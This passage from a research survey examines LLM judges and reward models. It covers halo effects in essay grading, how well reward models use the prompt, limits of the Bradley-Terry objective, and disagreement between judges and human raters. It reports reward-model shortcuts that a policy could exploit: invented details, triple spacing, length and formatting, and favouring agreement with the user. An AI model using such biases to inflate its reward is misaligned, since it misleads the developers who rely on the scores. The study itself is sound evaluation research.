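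The correlations between the judges' scores on different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Like Thorndike's figures for the cadets, these raw correlations overstate halo, because a student who writes grammatically is also more likely to argue well. Sunkavalli therefore first removes the part of these correlations that the essay's overall quality can explain.

The method uses a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how good each essay is, how severe each judge is and how hard each competency is. If Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives score category k, the model is:

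log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − effect of the repeat − difficulty of step k

From this, the researcher can calculate the score to expect from a given judge on each competency. The residual is what remains:

residual = (actual score − expected score) / (standard deviation the model expects)

Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies, over the ten possible pairs. A residual is the judge's score minus the score the model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 out of 200 on each of the five competencies. A judge with strong halo might give 160 on all five, so every residual would be +40. Another judge might give 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, so those residuals would be +40 and −40. If a judge's residuals often rise and fall together from essay to essay, they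 correlate strongly.

Residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Ordinary agreement scores do not show this difference. Nova 2 Lite's total scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.51.

Whether 0.264 is high depends on how much residual halo human raters show. This was difficult to measure with the ENEM data, which contain only one set of human scores per essay and do not identify the raters. Sunkavalli therefore used trained raters of English essays from ASAP, another public collection. Their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. These baselines averaged 0.148, and the judges exceeded that average by just over the 0.10 that the plan required.

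Sunkavalli then had judges score the same two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed.

| ASAP essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This check replaces the original comparison, but Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the check was not originally planned and the statistic depends heavily on how it is calculated. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

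This jump probably occurs because the model estimates an essay's quality from the scores themselves. With only two human raters, their shared impression of an essay largely determines its estimated quality, so little of that impression remains in the residuals. Once the judges outnumber the humans, the estimate moves towards the judges' consensus, and a human who likes an essay more than the judges do will have positive residuals on every trait. Residual halo therefore partly measures how far a rater's general impression differs from the group's.

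The measure can detect an impression specific to one judge, but it may miss substitution when all the judges answer the same proxy question. If all 12 judges rewarded fluent prose under every competency, for example, the model would treat fluency as part of the essay's quality and subtract it.

It can also overstate halo. A judge that uses a narrower range of scores than the others will tend to score weak essays too high and strong essays too low on every competency. Its residuals will then correlate even if it assesses each competency separately.

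Some of the halo seems to come from scoring everything in one reply, since the halo roughly halved for the six cheaper judges when each competency had its own prompt. Criteria in the same prompt can also affect each other in other ways. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded HealthBench criteria both separately and together. About 11% of its verdicts differed between the two methods, and all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Rerunning the same prompt barely changed its verdicts, so random variation cannot explain the differences. But grading the criteria together did not necessarily bring the verdicts closer to one general impression.

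### Evidence from inside two judges

The most direct evidence against a single impression comes from Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on one criterion at a time, and recorded the models' internal activations just before each score. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they then looked for features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or more often on those experts had rated poorly.

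They found between 42 and 87 such features per criterion. Because a different sample of summaries would give a slightly different list, they selected the features twice, on separate halves of the training data. For the same criterion, the overlap between the two lists was 86% of the shorter list in Gemma and 83% in Qwen. For different criteria, it was only 62% and 40%. If the activations had contained only a general impression, the lists for different criteria should have overlapped almost as much as those for the same one.

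SummEval has ratings from crowd workers, who scored the four criteria almost interchangeably, and from experts, who distinguished between them more clearly. The relationships between each judge's scores on the four criteria were closer to those in the experts' ratings, though neither judge reproduced the experts' pattern. GPT-3.5 had seemed to separate the criteria less clearly than the experts did on the same benchmark, so newer judges may be better at this, but the studies used different prompts and scoring methods.

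The differences between the feature lists don't show that judges apply the stated criterion. Haldar and colleagues chose the features for coherence using expert ratings of coherence, and those for fluency using expert ratings of fluency. The lists could therefore differ even if a judge's activations were the same whatever criterion the prompt contained. The comparison does show that the activations contain information about several qualities. Changing the criterion in the prompt while keeping the expert ratings fixed would test whether the criterion determines which quality the judge uses.

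The judges' fluency scores agreed with the experts' scores less than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was −0.419 for Gemma and −0.106 for Qwen. Simple classifiers trained on the selected features reached 0.558 and 0.600. The features seem to contain information about fluency that the judges' scores did not reflect.

The judges may instead have applied the fluency criterion literally. The prompt's definition of fluency rules out formatting and capitalisation errors, and every SummEval summary is in lower case, so a literal judge would mark them all down. The experts ignored this fault, so the classifier would learn to ignore it too. Alpha is lower when a judge is consistently stricter than the experts, so the negative figures do not mean that the judges preferred the less fluent summaries.

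### Usefulness as the common factor

None of these studies asked judges whether a response was useful, so they can't show that usefulness is what the criterion scores share. The common factor may also depend on the task. For the summaries that Hu and colleagues damaged, it seems to have been mostly freedom from contradictions and grammatical errors. A school essay isn't meant to be useful to its reader, so any general impression of it is more likely to be about the quality of the writing.

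When two qualities really do go together, a high correlation between a judge's scores for them doesn't show whether the judge measured them separately. Suppose correctness and completeness each correlate with usefulness at 0.8 and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), and so will the scores of a judge that measures both perfectly. Now suppose another judge considers only usefulness, and random variation in each of its two scores reduces that score's correlation with usefulness to 0.8. Its scores will also correlate at 0.64, so no analysis of the correlations between scores can distinguish the two judges. Comparison with human labels doesn't solve this problem, because the labels can share a common factor of their own, as the correlated ratings in HelpSteer2 do.

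Correlated criteria can still be worth keeping, because two criteria may agree on most responses but differ on the few where the decision depends on them. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Three of the five still mattered separately at the threshold for accepting the work, because an attempt could fail on one of them alone.

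Researchers could test whether usefulness is the common factor by replacing a correct fact in a medical answer with a dangerous error and leaving the grammar alone. The answer would become much less useful, so a judge that was scoring usefulness instead of grammar would lower the grammar score. They could also test the opposite case by adding spelling mistakes that don't obscure the advice. The grammar score should then fall, although the answer is nearly as useful as before.

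## Do reward models score the answer to the prompt, or something easier?

Most reward models receive only a prompt and a response, though some newer ones also take a written principle. They are usually meant to score how well the response answers the prompt. The obvious proxy for this is how good the response looks on its own. The better of two answers often looks better even to someone who hasn't seen the prompt, so a reward model that ignored the prompt could still do well on many ordinary test pairs.

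### The Bradley-Terry objective

The two responses in a training pair usually answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns their scores into a probability. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, then:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training then minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

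loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* why a reward model can widen this gap without using the prompt. There are vastly more possible responses than training pairs, so a given pair of responses normally appears under only one prompt. Suppose people chose "Random Access Memory" over a vague answer when the prompt asked what RAM stands for, and "Read-Only Memory" over a different vague answer when it asked about ROM. A reward model that ignores the prompt can rank both pairs correctly by scoring both definitions above the vague answers.

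Only pairs like these would force the model to use the prompt:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What does RAM stand for? | Random Access Memory | Read-Only Memory |
| What does ROM stand for? | Read-Only Memory | Random Access Memory |

A score that ignores the prompt can't rank each definition above the other. The best it can do is score them equally, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on each pair, the same as guessing. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, because both responses are attempts to answer the same prompt.

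This argument shows that the objective allows a model to ignore the prompt, but not that models do so. A single crude cue, such as length, does not fit the data well. If people choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, the best score based on length alone lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. To fit much of the data, a score that ignores the prompt has to combine many cues, such as fluency, internal consistency and well-known facts. The prompt is still useful for pairs that these cues don't decide.

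### Scores that shift with the prompt

The objective also leaves comparisons between prompts unconstrained, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show. Adding an amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing in the loss, because it cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

A model can therefore rank the responses to each prompt perfectly and still score a poor answer to one prompt above an excellent answer to another. This matters when developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same pairs in different ways and had each select the top 30% of a pool. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the responses selected by the Bradley-Terry model averaged 3.04, compared with 3.22 for a model trained to predict each response's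 rating and 2.83 expected from random selection. The two models' accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt differed by only 1.3 points, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown little difference between them.

Asking people to compare responses to different prompts would constrain these shifts, because c(x) would no longer cancel. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) discusses this option, which assumes that people judge responses to different prompts on the same scale.

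The shifts also complicate the tests described next. If a response's score changes when a researcher changes its prompt, the cause may be a shift that affects every response equally, rather than a change in how well this response fits the prompt.

### Tests that change the prompt

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark of pairs like RAM and ROM, which they called Contrast Instructions. They searched four datasets for prompts with similar wording but different right answers. One pair asks for the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models, and the other datasets cover translation, paraphrase and summaries. The researchers then measured two things:

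- response consistency: how often the right response to a prompt scores higher than the other prompt's response
- instruction consistency: how often a response scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models built on LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| The same, with two corrections | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |
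| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The low instruction consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because arbitrary shifts in scores between prompts could push it towards 50% even in a model that ranked responses well. These shifts don't affect response consistency, which was only 47.7% on summaries, although the choice was between a summary of the right article and one of a different article. In one example, one article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm and the other about a couple having fertility treatment. Matching the names would have been enough to choose correctly, so the reward model evidently hadn't learned to compare the response with the prompt. Its training data may never have required this comparison, if both summaries in each pair described the same article.

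One correction replaced words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averaged each score with those of similar training examples. Neither added pairs in which the prompt decides the winner, which may be why they helped so little. The experiment is also old and used a small model from 2023. Its human figures come from three of the researchers, who answered 100 examples.

Newer reward models' scores clearly depend on whether the prompt matches the response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under their own prompts and under four others chosen at random. For six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the response's own prompt gave the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, where chance is 20%. When the researchers replaced the response with a stock reply that thanked the user for the question, the original prompt gave the highest score only about as often as chance,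 so the result can't be explained by some prompts raising the score of any response.

A reward model may be able to recognise an unrelated prompt from its topic alone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sets a harder test with 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt tailored to each response. When the task was to define armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each response is the right one for exactly one of the four prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would choose correctly in half of the comparisons between two responses and a quarter of the choices among all four.

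| Reward model | Own prompt beats four unrelated ones | RMGAP, two responses | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Chance | 20% | 50% | 25% |

Of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, the Skywork model had the highest accuracy on pairs. It nearly always detects an unrelated prompt, but it often fails to detect what kind of answer the user wants. Some of its errors may be defensible, since language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the researchers checked only a fifth of the tasks by hand. Even so, the results show that the model's score depends at least partly on the prompt.

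A reward model can also use the prompt in the wrong way. In one test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), the same Skywork model scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, and gave higher scores when the attribute was "white" or "male". The size of the increase depended on the response. Responses that a model had written for the "white" prompt gained 0.331, while those written for the "black" prompt gained 0.153. Because of this 0.178 difference, changing the attribute could change which response wins under a given prompt.

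### When the gap stays the same

Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts of training pairs with others from the same dataset, and the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B still gave the two responses in each pair close to the original score gap. They conclude that the gap depends mostly on the responses. This result seems to conflict with the newer evidence.

Both results can be true, because an unrelated prompt may lower the scores of both responses by a similar amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. What the gap should be is also unclear. If two chemistry answers appear under a request for a poem, neither does what the user asked, but the better-written one may still deserve the higher score. The pairs in Contrast Instructions are more informative because changing the prompt changes which response should score higher.

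Mao and colleagues use the gaps to separate a prompt-free part of the score from a prompt-related part. The prompt-free gap, d, is the amount that has to be subtracted to leave the model with no preference on average across prompts:

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − d) = ½

Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 1 under another, equally weighted prompt. Then the prompt-free gap d is 2, and the prompt-related gap is +1 under the original prompt and −1 under the other. The full method gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce the two responses. During training, the researchers update the model first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and return the others to the pool for later. They report better accuracy than strong alternatives. But a large prompt-free gap is sometimes correct, because a response full of false statements is worse than an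 accurate one under almost any prompt.

### Deleting the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the prompt. They studied reward models for maths, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from preferences, so the Bradley-Terry argument does not apply to them. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, changed part of the input and recorded the absolute change in each score.

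Deleting the question changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution did. Deleting everything in the solution except the final answer changed them most. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K. Swapping in a different question had an intermediate effect.

The reward model could also choose good solutions without the question. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 64.4% of questions correctly on average across four maths benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised this to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it was not. With four attempts, the figures were 66.2% and 65.3%, so deleting the question halved the gain.

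Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people have claimed. However, a written solution usually repeats the numbers in the question and makes the goal clear, so deleting the question may remove little information. All the solutions also came from a model that had read the question, so the reward model rarely had to reject a good solution to a different problem.

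The experiment with changed numbers supports the opposite conclusion. Changing the numbers in a question normally makes a correct solution wrong, so the solution's score should change a good deal. The reward model evidently compared the solution with the question when it was given one, although absolute changes in score don't show whether the scores moved in the right direction. A stricter test would give the model two coherent solutions, each correct for a slightly different version of the question.

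### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how far a response reflects its prompt by trying to reconstruct the prompt. They represent the prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. A decoder then predicts this embedding from features of the response. The score is the prediction error:

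misalignment = ‖predicted prompt embedding − actual prompt embedding‖²

The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt differ in length and tone but share the content the prompt asked for, so the decoder should learn to rely on that content.

In a test, GPT-4o mini rewrote responses that people had chosen, keeping the facts but changing the style. The original had a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But between a chosen response and a rejected one, the decoder picked the chosen one only about half the time.

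The second result supports a step in the Bradley-Terry argument. In ordinary preference data, the rejected response reflects the prompt about as clearly as the chosen one, so a reward model can learn little about relevance from such pairs. The result also means that the decoder can't reliably distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that stays on topic, because the prompt is as easy to infer from either.

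Lu and colleagues add the error to the training loss, which raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Their method has trouble with refusals, because a response that declines a dangerous request may look off-topic while a harmful answer fits the prompt closely. They therefore leave the error out of the loss when it is much higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

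### The effect of one attribute

None of these tests identifies what a reward model scores instead of how well a response fits the prompt. Comparing average scores is not enough to identify it. If positive film reviews score higher than negative ones, the reason may be that the negative reviews in the sample contain more typos.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate the causal effect of an attribute such as positive sentiment. Let Y(1) be a response with the attribute and Y(0) the same response without it. The average effect is:

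effect = average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here R is the score and X is the prompt. Nobody has both versions of a response, so the researchers ask a language model to rewrite it, changing only the sentiment. Rewriters don't follow this instruction perfectly. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos too. The researchers therefore have the first rewrite rewritten back to the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites. If positive sentiment adds 1 point to the score and correcting the typos adds 0.5, a negative original and its positive rewrite differ by 1.5 points, but the two rewrites differ by 1 because both have the typos corrected.

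| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 2.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 1.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 1.5, which includes the effect of correcting typos. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the correct effect, 1.0.

This assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score with or without the attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for helpfulness. If the rewriter makes responses longer when it makes them more helpful, and shorter when it makes them less helpful, the estimate would include the effect of length.

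RATE measures which attributes affect a score, and some of them should. Most developers would welcome a large effect of helpfulness, for example. To find out whether a reward model is scoring something easier in place of the answer, researchers also need to know which attributes should not raise the score.

### An automated search for biases

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that uses an LLM judge to help decide which attributes of a response count as biases. First, a language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain high scores. Other models then make small edits to produce one version of each response with the attribute and one without it. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's average score but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with it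 less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising attributes, a model generates variations on them, and the process repeats.

The researchers applied it across 20 topics to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They found 17 candidate biases, and 10 of them held up on new prompts.

The oddest finding was that, when users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, putting three spaces between words raised the reward model's score by 0.41 in the batch where the search proposed it. The judge preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time. The search arrived at spacing after trying typos and repeated words, which both lowered the score, so the reward model did penalize some kinds of sloppy text.

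A more serious bias appeared when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with invented quotations from officials, so the researchers tested other invented details too. Adding invented details raised the score by 2.52, which implies a 93% chance that people would prefer the response under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the response with invented details in only 15.6% of comparisons. The reward model may be scoring how specific and well informed a response sounds.

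The judge is also a grader, so it could be wrong about some attributes, but few people would defend triple spacing or details about an event that did not happen. Wang and colleagues also found that the reward model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so a score can depend on formatting without ignoring the prompt.

### Length, format and agreement

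Length is the best-known shortcut, and the bias starts in the preference labels. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier figures showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) puts the share at 59% for Anthropic's helpfulness data. Some of this preference is reasonable, because fuller answers take more words, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out.

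RM-Bench separates style from correctness by giving each right and wrong answer in three versions: short, long, and long with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would get all the Easy pairs right and all the Hard pairs wrong. *Patterning in Practice* gives results for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, before and after a correction.

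| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

When trained on the original data, the model picked the wrong answer in more than half of the Hard pairs. Retraining it with new weights on the training pairs reduced the performance gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. These weights were based on estimates of how giving more weight to each training pair would change performance on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs.

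The correction made the model less dependent on style but no better at recognising right answers. Accuracy rose on the Hard pairs, fell by about as much on the Easy pairs, and fell slightly on the Normal pairs. The researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests of style.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that reward models could use the format of maths answers in RewardBench as a shortcut. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one put it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The formatting therefore contributed to the high original score, but it doesn't explain all of it, because a model that judged only the format would choose the incorrect solution every time after the swap.

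Agreement with the user is a different kind of shortcut because a reward model has to use the prompt, which contains the user's opinion, to detect it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe how a model can learn this shortcut from training data in which the chosen responses mostly agree with the user. The model would then score whether the response agrees with the user instead of how well it answers the prompt.

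### Methods that correct for shortcuts

Some corrections train the reward model to ignore particular changes. Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On a set of difficult chat questions, this reduced the accuracy lost to harmless changes in the inputs from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original ones fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Some of the original accuracy may have come from cues that the paraphrases removed.

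Ye and colleagues correct for several shortcuts at once. One part of their method measures features such as length and tone in each batch of training examples and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = sum over features of (correlation between score and feature)²

The penalty discourages scores that rise with length, whether the extra length is padding or useful detail. If complete answers are longer, removing the whole correlation between length and score also removes some information about quality. Someone also has to list the shortcuts in advance, and probably nobody would have listed triple spacing.

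*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model, InfoRM, that doesn't need a list of shortcuts to correct. It compresses each prompt and response into a representation that should keep what predicts human preference and discard the rest. This can remove accidental details, but compression alone gives the model no reason to discard length, because length predicts preference in the training data. Any correction that leaves other shortcuts in place may also shift the bias to them once another model trains against the score.

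### Ignoring the prompt or learning the labels

A reward model may give a long, confident, wrong answer a high score either because it failed to compare the answer with the prompt, or because it did compare them but had learned from its training data that people choose such answers.

Changing the prompt can separate these explanations. A model that ignores the prompt will fail on RAM and ROM, where each definition is right for only one of the prompts. A model that learned to favour length should do well there, because the two definitions are about equally long, but it will fail when a short right answer competes with a long wrong one. The 2026 results suggest that favouring length is a bigger problem in current reward models than ignoring the prompt, though their scores on RMGAP show that they still miss much of what prompts require.

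The remedies also differ. A model that ignores the prompt needs training pairs in which the better response depends on the prompt. If the labels favor longer responses, adding pairs labeled the same way will only strengthen the model's preference for length.

A model can also exaggerate a preference while fitting its labels correctly. Suppose people choose the longer response in 60% of pairs and nothing else separates the two. The best score gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which predicts that people will choose the longer response 60% of the time. But a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring response will keep the longer one every time. Real pairs differ in other ways, so the effect will usually be weaker. It may still help explain why, as *Patterning in Practice* reports, reward models turn a mild preference for length in the data into a strong one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet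 attribute the fault to both the data and the learning process.

A reward model that faithfully learned its labels answers the right question if the developer wants to predict which response people will choose, even if people choose badly. If the developer wants correct answers, that prediction is a proxy for correctness.

The reward model's score for invented details could come from the labels or from the model itself. Annotators who don't check facts might also prefer a detailed account of an event that never happened, and the reward model could have learned this from them. Researchers could test this by having one group label the same pairs quickly and another label them after checking every claim. If the reward model agreed with the first group and not the second, the labels would probably be the cause.

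## When graders and people disagree, which of them has left the criterion?

Most of the experiments described so far count a verdict as wrong when it differs from a human label. But human raters can also substitute an easier question for the criterion, or apply unwritten rules. A judge that applies the criterion literally will then appear to make errors, even though the raters are the ones who didn't follow it. This is the strongest alternative explanation to the claim that graders substitute easier questions, because both would produce the same agreement figures.

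### People who depart from a written rule

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe long definitions of harmful content that they developed at Cisco with help from AI. The harassment definition is over 300 lines long and includes rulings on borderline cases. Human annotators and three LLMs applied the definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench. Three annotators were not unanimous about whether the user intended a non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the LLMs. The gap was much smaller for harassment (4.3% and 3.8%).

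Berlin and Swanda then read all 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most LLMs. Some annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, although they had to judge each category separately with a yes or no. Others flagged content that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the definition's rules. This fits the definition of substitution, with "does this look harmful?" as the proxy question. Berlin and Swanda argue that category definitions like these contain more detail than people can keep in mind, and cite Kahneman and Frederick's work on attribute substitution.

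Berlin and Swanda were interpreting their own document, and they don't report how many of the 91 cases involved each mistake. Agreement among LLMs doesn't prove them right, either. Still, the definitions include rules for such cases, so this is fairly direct evidence that people sometimes depart from a written criterion.

### Judges that agree with one another more than with people

Most criteria are much shorter, and it is harder to tell whether the grader or the person has departed from them. The largest comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), used 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks and grouped into nine panels. Two panels have only "met or not met" criteria, and the other seven mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5.

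Three of the judges were inexpensive LLMs: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. All four were given the same criterion texts, without examples, while the human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions.

The table shows agreement on the seven panels with ordered levels. The measure is a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

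| Panel | Judges with one another | Judges with the labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED-Turn (single chatbot replies) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole conversations) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR Topical-Chat (dialogue replies) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
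| USR PersonaChat (dialogue replies) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every panel, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. This held when the judges graded a whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when more expensive models from the same companies replaced them.

This pattern doesn't show whether the judges or the human labelers misapplied the criterion. If 30% of the labels are wrong and every judge applies the criterion perfectly, the judges will agree with each other on every response and match 70% of the labels. The figures will be the same if the labels are all correct and the judges all make the same mistakes on 30% of responses.

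The last column shows how much the raters disagreed among themselves. On four of the six panels with this figure, the judges matched the labels more closely than one rater matched the rest. The labels therefore contain a good deal of disagreement, which limits how closely any judge could match them. The judges' closer match doesn't show that they are better than people, because a single rating is noisier than an average.

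### What the HelpSteer2 and LFQA labels measure

HelpSteer2 is a public set of assistant replies that people rated for several qualities. Rao and Callison-Burch worded its correctness criterion for the judges to require all the pertinent facts and no factual errors. In their sample of 90 replies, the correctness labels correlated at 0.94 with the overall helpfulness labels, so either set predicts about 88% of the variation in the other.

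The correlation between the raters' helpfulness and correctness scores could reflect a halo effect or a real link, since a reply that gets facts wrong is usually less helpful. Either way, a judge that ignored correctness and rated helpfulness as the raters did would match the correctness labels very closely, perhaps more closely than a judge that checked every fact.

The four judges' agreement with the correctness labels was only 0.16 to 0.30. On verbosity, where a reader can see how much detail a reply contains, their agreement was 0.58 to 0.69.

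Always guessing the most common level for each quality matches 60.0% of the HelpSteer2 labels exactly. The four judges all did worse, matching between 39.2% and 54.6%. The comparison favours the guess, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the levels from the same labels they tested the guess on. The guess has a kappa of zero, while the judges distinguished better replies from worse ones to some extent.

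In LFQA, Reddit users and ChatGPT answered the same questions, and crowd workers rated the answers for factuality, formality and amount of information. Guessing the most common rating matches 61.1% of the workers' ratings, and guessing based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matches 68.1%. The judges matched between 65.0% and 71.6%, and none differed significantly from the guess based on who wrote the answer.

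Authorship predicts the labels, as surface features do in other test sets, but this doesn't show how the raters decided. ChatGPT's answers may really be more formal and detailed. Authorship was also a worse guide to factuality, matching only 56.7% of the labels. The judges' kappas with the labels were between 0.43 and 0.51, compared with 0.28 for the authorship guess, so the labels probably also reflect differences between individual answers that the judges could detect.

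### Top marks for an answer with an error

One of the ChatGPT answers in LFQA states that LED TVs "use light emitting diodes to create images". DeepSeek objected that these are LCD TVs with LED backlighting, so the diodes supply light and a liquid-crystal panel forms the picture. Luna and Gemini identified the same error.

The factuality criterion has four levels:

1. completely inaccurate
2. partially accurate, with significant inaccuracies or important details missing
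3. mostly accurate, with at most minor inaccuracies or omissions
4. entirely accurate

Two of the three raters chose level 4 and the third chose level 3. Rao and Callison-Burch round the average of 3.67 to 4. All the judges chose level 2.

If the statement about diodes is false, the answer isn't entirely accurate, and the two raters who gave it top marks didn't follow the criterion's wording. But level 2 is right only if the error is significant, and the criterion doesn't define "significant". The third rater may have applied the levels best, although rounding removed that rater's doubt from the label. A lenient reader could still defend the top mark, because the diodes help produce the picture.

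Across the whole panel, the raters were more generous than Jev, putting 50 of 120 answers at the top level for factuality, while Jev put 12 of 118 there. The raters seem to have shared a looser idea of "entirely accurate" than the criterion states. Careless or random rating doesn't explain the gap well, because Jev should then have matched the labels more often where all three raters agreed. It matched 17.4% of those labels and 46.3% of the labels where the raters were split.

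### Standards that the text leaves out

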